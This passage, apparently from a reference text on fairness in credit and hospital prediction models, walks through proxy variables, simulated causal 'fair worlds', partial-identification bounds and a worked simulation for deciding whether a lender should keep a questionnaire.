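4. If the check is too expensive for everyone, pay for it in a sample, and ask those applicants to report their group voluntarily. The sample shows how postcode relates to stability in each group. It needs to be fairly large, since 100 stable members of group 1 would give the share living in the north to within about 9 percentage points.
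5. Compare repayment by postcode within each group. If northerners repay no more often than southerners of the same group, as in the more segregated example, the lender should remove the postcode. Here they repay 25 points more often, so it can stay.
6. Check whether the postcode is equally informative about stability in both groups. It isn't, because stable people in group 1 are less likely to live in the north. Including group membership would correct the forecasts, but American lenders can't use race, so they would need a better measure of stability.
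7. Train the model with and without the postcode, and compare the results for each group. Without the postcode, group 1 gets 250 loans, of which 175 are repaid and 75 default. With it, the group gets 200 loans, of which 170 are repaid and only 30 default. Removing the postcode equalizes the refusal rates for stable applicants, but it raises them to 50% in both groups.

On these numbers, a lender that can't afford to measure stability should keep the postcode. But stable applicants in group 1 still face three times the refusal rate of those in group 0, so the lender could offer applicants from the south the financial check before refusing them. Checking all 500 southerners would cost half as much as checking everyone, and it would find the 100 who are stable. To fund their loans from the same budget, the lender would have to turn down 100 northerners, and without checking them it couldn't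 tell which ones were unstable. If it chose them at random, 418 of the 500 loans would be repaid, compared with 410 with the postcode alone.

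## How far do results from simulated causal models carry over to real data?

The lender's decision procedure used numbers that no real lender has, such as the share of stable applicants in each postcode. Many studies in earlier sections have the same weakness, because their researchers wrote the equations that produced the data.

### What a simulation can show

In a simulation, a researcher can look up each applicant's stability, whether they would have repaid, and what would have happened if they had moved north. Real records can't show what would have happened after a different choice, because nobody lives in both places at once. *Position* (Poinsot, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to test causal methods, argues that simulations are therefore essential. A researcher can also change one thing at a time, such as the noise in a proxy, and see what follows, but a simulation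 contains only what its designer knew how to include.

### A world in which the protected attribute has no effect

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, use this freedom to score credit models in a "fictitious and normatively desired" world. Their ordinary world has five equations:

- A := 1 or 0 with equal probability (protected attribute)
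- C := a draw from a gamma distribution (age)
- L := a draw from a gamma distribution that depends on C and A (loan amount)
- D := 1 with a probability that depends on C and A (debt)
- Y := 1 with a probability that depends on L, D, C and A (failure to repay)

The fair world uses the same equations and random draws, but the last three equations treat everyone as a member of the unprotected group. The researchers ran the simulation 25 times, with 10,000 people in each world. The table shows the average gaps between groups, in percentage points, for models trained and tested on the same kind of data. Predictive value is the share of positive predictions that are correct.

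| Data | Selection rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary world | 17.5 | 21.8 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.887 |
| Fair world | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.897 |
| Ordinary data adjusted by fairadapt | 1.8 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0.886 |
| Ordinary data adjusted by warping | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.893 |

Leininger and colleagues also trained models on ordinary data with a growing penalty for differences between the groups' average forecasts. The penalty lowered the AUC on ordinary test data but raised it on data from the fair world.

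Suppose, for example, that prejudice lowers repayment by 1 point in group 1, so that Y := U − A + n, and that the questionnaire has a reliability of one half in both groups. In the fair world, Y := U + n.

| Forecast | Mean squared error, ordinary world | Mean squared error, fair world |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate in the ordinary world (0.5P − A) | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Same average for both groups (0.5P − 0.5) | 1.75 | 1.75 |

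The reversal follows from the definition of the fair world. Both groups fail to repay at the same rate in that world, which is one of the exceptional cases where the usual fairness measures can agree. Lenders still face the trade-off because they collect repayments in the ordinary world. Whether to judge a model by the fair world is a moral question, and Leininger and colleagues justify doing so by assuming that the differences between groups come entirely from discrimination and biased data collection.

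The last two rows of the first table are a real test because their results aren't true by definition. Fairadapt and warping both try to reconstruct the fair world from ordinary data. Warping, for example, moves a person from the 70th percentile of the protected group to the 70th percentile of the unprotected group. Both methods came close, which the researchers could check because they had simulated the fair world.

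The researchers then applied fairadapt and warping to 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin, where lenders approved 48.6% of Black applicants and 67.9% of white applicants. The largest gap between groups fell from 19 points to 1.1 with fairadapt and 2.5 with warping, while the AUC barely changed. But the paper's results table lists the fair world as "unknown". The methods had changed the outcomes as well as the features, raising the approval rate for Black applicants to about 68%. Changing randomly chosen rejections of Black applicants to approvals until the rates matched would probably have closed much of the gap too. The test on real data therefore shows that the methods make results similar across groups, but not that they identify which applicants a fair lender would have approved.

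The methods also need the correct causal graph and assume that there are no hidden common causes, even though a hidden common cause is the usual reason for using a proxy.

### A hospital model with one proxy

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on conflicts between the goals of trustworthy AI, simulate 6,000 patients to compare five ways of predicting who will return to hospital within 30 days. The equations are:

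- A := 1 or 0 with equal probability (age group)
- E := 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability (hospital)
- X₁ := 0.8A + chance (laboratory result)
- X₂ := 0, 1.5 or 3, depending on the hospital, + chance (an artefact of how the hospital records images)
- Z := 1 if 2.5A + a constant + chance passes a threshold (insurance type)
- Y := 1 if 1.5X₁ + 1.5Z + 0.2A + policy(E) + a constant + chance passes a threshold (readmission)

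The policy effect is 0.2, 0.8 or −0.3, depending on the hospital. The researchers call Z an unfair proxy for age, although in these equations insurance type also causes readmission.

The causal model uses only the laboratory result and the hospital. The comparison models are an ordinary model, one with noise added to every feature for privacy, one with a penalty for differences between age groups, and a partly causal one trained on a wider range of simulated hospitals. The causal model performed best on four of the five goals.

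| Goal | Measure | Reason for the causal model's result |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Change in the prediction when insurance type is switched | It doesn't use insurance type, so the change is zero |
| Explainability | Share of variation in predictions that comes from the laboratory result and hospital | It uses nothing else, so the share is 100% |
| Privacy | How well an attacker can work out a patient's insurance type | Its predictions don't depend on insurance type |
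| Accuracy | AUC | It is the only model that is told the hospital |
| Robustness | Squared error of the predicted probabilities at a hospital left out of training | It came second to the partly causal model |

Binkyte and colleagues acknowledge that the causal model had the true graph, that its perfect explainability score is trivial, and that they tried only one set of coefficients. The accuracy result also needs a fairer comparison. The study didn't include a model with the laboratory result, the hospital and insurance type, which should predict at least as well as the causal model because insurance type affects readmission.

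The partly causal model's result is more informative. It lacked the full causal graph, but it was trained on data from six hospitals, four of them artificial, and it predicted better than the other models at the hospital left out of training. This agrees with Pike's finding that a model trained on many hospitals could use measurement timing at other hospitals.

### How a design can settle the result

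Which model looks robust in a simulation can depend on a single coefficient. In the two training hospitals simulated by Binkyte and colleagues, the image artefact rises from 0 to 1.5 while the policy effect rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Ignoring noise, a model that relies on the artefact learns to add about 0.4 to the predicted effect for each unit of artefact. At the third hospital, where the artefact is 3, it predicts a policy effect of 0.2 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.4, but the true effect is −0.3. If they had set the true effect there to 1.4, relying on the artefact would have improved the forecasts.

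Here the shift affects the feature presumed to be unreliable, as in the earlier simulation where the sign of a non-causal feature's coefficient changed. A fair comparison would also include shifts in the causes.

Linear equations can make a remedy look better than it is. In a lending simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), repayment records are biased against one group, and forcing equal selection rates removes every gap between the groups. According to the study, this happens because the bias lowers everyone's record in that group by the same amount. Adding a constant can undo a uniform bias like this, but not one that affects only some members.

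Simulated data can also contain accidental clues to the causal graph. In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) found that variables in typical simulations have higher variance the further they are from the first causes. Some algorithms seemed excellent at finding causal graphs, but a simple method that exploited this pattern did equally well. Rescaling every variable to the same variance made the algorithms fail. The lender's first model has the same pattern, since stability has a variance of 1 and its two effects, the questionnaire score and repayment, have variances of 2.

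Researchers can unintentionally produce simulation results that favour their method. To show how, Pawel, Kook and Reeve invented a prediction method that they expected to have no advantage (*Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, 2022). In the simulation they had planned, it did no better than standard methods. It looked superior after they added a non-linear effect and more useless features, dropped the closest competitor, and reported only the cases with little data per feature.

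Results from a simulation based on real records may still not carry over to real data. Poinsot and colleagues tested RealCause, a program that learns from real data and generates artificial data with a chosen causal effect. In one standard test, where the true effect is 4.02, the effect in the generated data was off by only 0.17. But across 100 versions of the dataset, the average error was 0.95 and the worst was 9.45. The ranking of causal methods also changed from one version to another.

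*The Causal Chambers* (2024) describes two devices that produce real measurements from well-understood physical systems, so researchers can check a method's answers without simulating data. On some tasks, methods performed differently on these measurements than on synthetic data. *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System* (2025), which uses one of the devices, argues that a method that fails on it will probably fail on harder problems, but that success on it guarantees little. The measurements aren't about people, so they can't show how a proxy affects different groups.

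### Bounding the answer instead of assuming a model

An analyst can examine what every causal model consistent with the data would imply, instead of choosing one. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) applies this approach to an auditor who sees only each person's group, recorded outcome and prediction. The auditor draws a causal graph of how the data might be flawed and sets a limit on the size of the flaw. A program then finds the smallest and largest values of a fairness measure among all the causal models that fit the data and these assumptions.

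They consider three kinds of flaw:

- **Proxy label bias:** the recorded outcome is only a proxy label, such as arrest.
- **Selection bias:** the data omit part of the population, such as applicants whom a lender refused.
- **Extra-classificatory policy bias:** the organization's other decisions affect the outcome, as when a lender's interest rates make some borrowers more likely to default.

All the benchmark datasets they examined that involve a real decision had at least one of these flaws, and about 60% had all three.

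A few wrong labels can hide a difference in approval rates between groups. In the first table in this reference, the lender approved 64 of 80 repayers in group a and 40 of 50 in group b, which is 80% in both. Suppose up to ten of the 200 labels (5%) are wrong. If the ten repayers the lender refused in group b would really have defaulted, it approved 100% of that group's true repayers. If ten of the defaulters it refused in group b would really have repaid, it approved only 40 of 60, or 67%. The recorded gap of zero could therefore hide an advantage of 20 points for group b or a disadvantage of 13.

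Fawkes and colleagues found even wider bounds when they combined two flaws in the data. They trained a model on the Adult income data to have equal error rates, then allowed for up to 5% wrong labels and 5% missing people. The upper bound on the gap in error rates reached its largest possible value. Across 14 datasets, the gap in selection rates was the most robust measure, partly because it doesn't use the outcome. Measures of how often predictions prove correct were the most fragile.

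These bounds describe the worst case, in which the errors fall where they distort the results most. Further assumptions can narrow them. In the COMPAS data on reoffending, if police never arrest innocent people, and if the chance of escaping arrest is unrelated to the risk score among offenders in the same group, then the recorded false negative rate is exactly right, however many offenders escape. But heavier policing of some neighbourhoods would probably violate the second assumption. Fawkes and colleagues advise auditors to start with few assumptions, so that they can see which ones produce the result.

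*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) estimates ranges for the contributions of different causal routes between an attribute and a score, without assuming linear equations. In a simulation with 50,000 cases, its 95% intervals contained the true values. In the COMPAS data, it attributed between 23 and 28 points of the racial gap in high-risk scores to hidden common causes of race and the score, but some of the intervals for age were more than 40 points wide.

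The interval for race is narrow largely because of the graph. Rho and colleagues used an algorithm and their own judgement to choose a single graph, in which race has no effect on the score, either directly or through criminal record. Hidden common causes must therefore account for the whole 25-point gap. A graph in which race affects arrests would divide the gap differently.

Bounds can also support a firm conclusion. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (2026) varies the assumed strength of a hidden confounder and checks whether a finding of unfairness still holds. In a test of sex discrimination with German credit data, the lower bound on its measure of harm never fell below 0.172, though this result applies only to the range of strengths tested. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) addresses the related problem of training a fair model when the analyst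 knows only part of the causal graph.

### A simulation for the lender's proxy

The following simulation tests whether the lender should keep its questionnaire. It has three settings: the questionnaire's reliability r, the number of points d by which it underrates group 1, and the share s of applicants whose scores an intervention scrambles.

- A := 0 or 1 with equal probability (group)
- U := chance, with variance 1 (stability)
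- X := chance, with variance 1 (income, here unrelated to stability)
- P := U − dA + m, where m has variance (1 − r) / r (questionnaire score)
- Y := X + U + n, where n has variance 1 (repayment)

The simulation draws every chance term independently from a normal distribution. It generates 10,000 applicants and fits two linear models of Y, one on X alone and one on X and P. It then generates another 10,000 applicants, shuffles the questionnaire scores among a randomly chosen share s of them, and tests both models on the second group. One run gives the mean squared error to within about 0.04, and averaging 100 runs narrows this to about 0.004.

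Readers can check the program's results against the algebra. In the model with the questionnaire, P has a weight of b = 1 / (1/r + d²/4), and the error is 2 − b × (1 − 2s). The error with income alone is always 2. The last column is for the case where nobody's score is shuffled and the lender approves every applicant with an above-average forecast.

| Reliability (r) | Offset (d) | Error, none shuffled | Error, 25% shuffled | Error, 75% shuffled | Approved: group 0 / group 1 |
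|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 1.80 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 50% / 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 1.81 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 53% / 47% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.75 | 2.25 | 50% / 50% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.56 | 1.78 | 2.22 | 57% / 43% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2.40 | 50% / 50% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 61% / 39% |

A more reliable questionnaire helps more when it works, but it also does more harm when an intervention scrambles its scores. For a given offset in the scores, it also widens the gap in approvals between groups, because the model gives the biased score more weight.

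The questionnaire stops helping once an intervention scrambles half the scores, regardless of the questionnaire's reliability and offset. That limit comes from the type of intervention, so the changes from the earlier comparison of regions are also worth testing. Under those changes, the questionnaire still helps when everyone's scores drift by up to one standard deviation, and it always helps when stability falls.

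Pawel and colleagues recommend writing the plan before running a simulation, so the lender should first decide which changes are plausible and how large a gap in approvals it would accept. The result favours keeping the questionnaire if the error stays below 2 in both groups under all these changes and the gap stays within the limit. It counts against the questionnaire if a plausible change raises either group's error above 2, or if the gap is too large and the lender has no lawful way to correct the offset.

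The lender can then add complications one at a time, as Poinsot and colleagues advise. For example, the offset could affect only some members of group 1, or the questionnaire could fail to distinguish among very stable people. If a complication changes the conclusion, the lender knows to check for it in its real data. The lender can estimate r and d with the second questionnaire and the sample of financial checks described earlier, but only later repayments can show whether s has risen.
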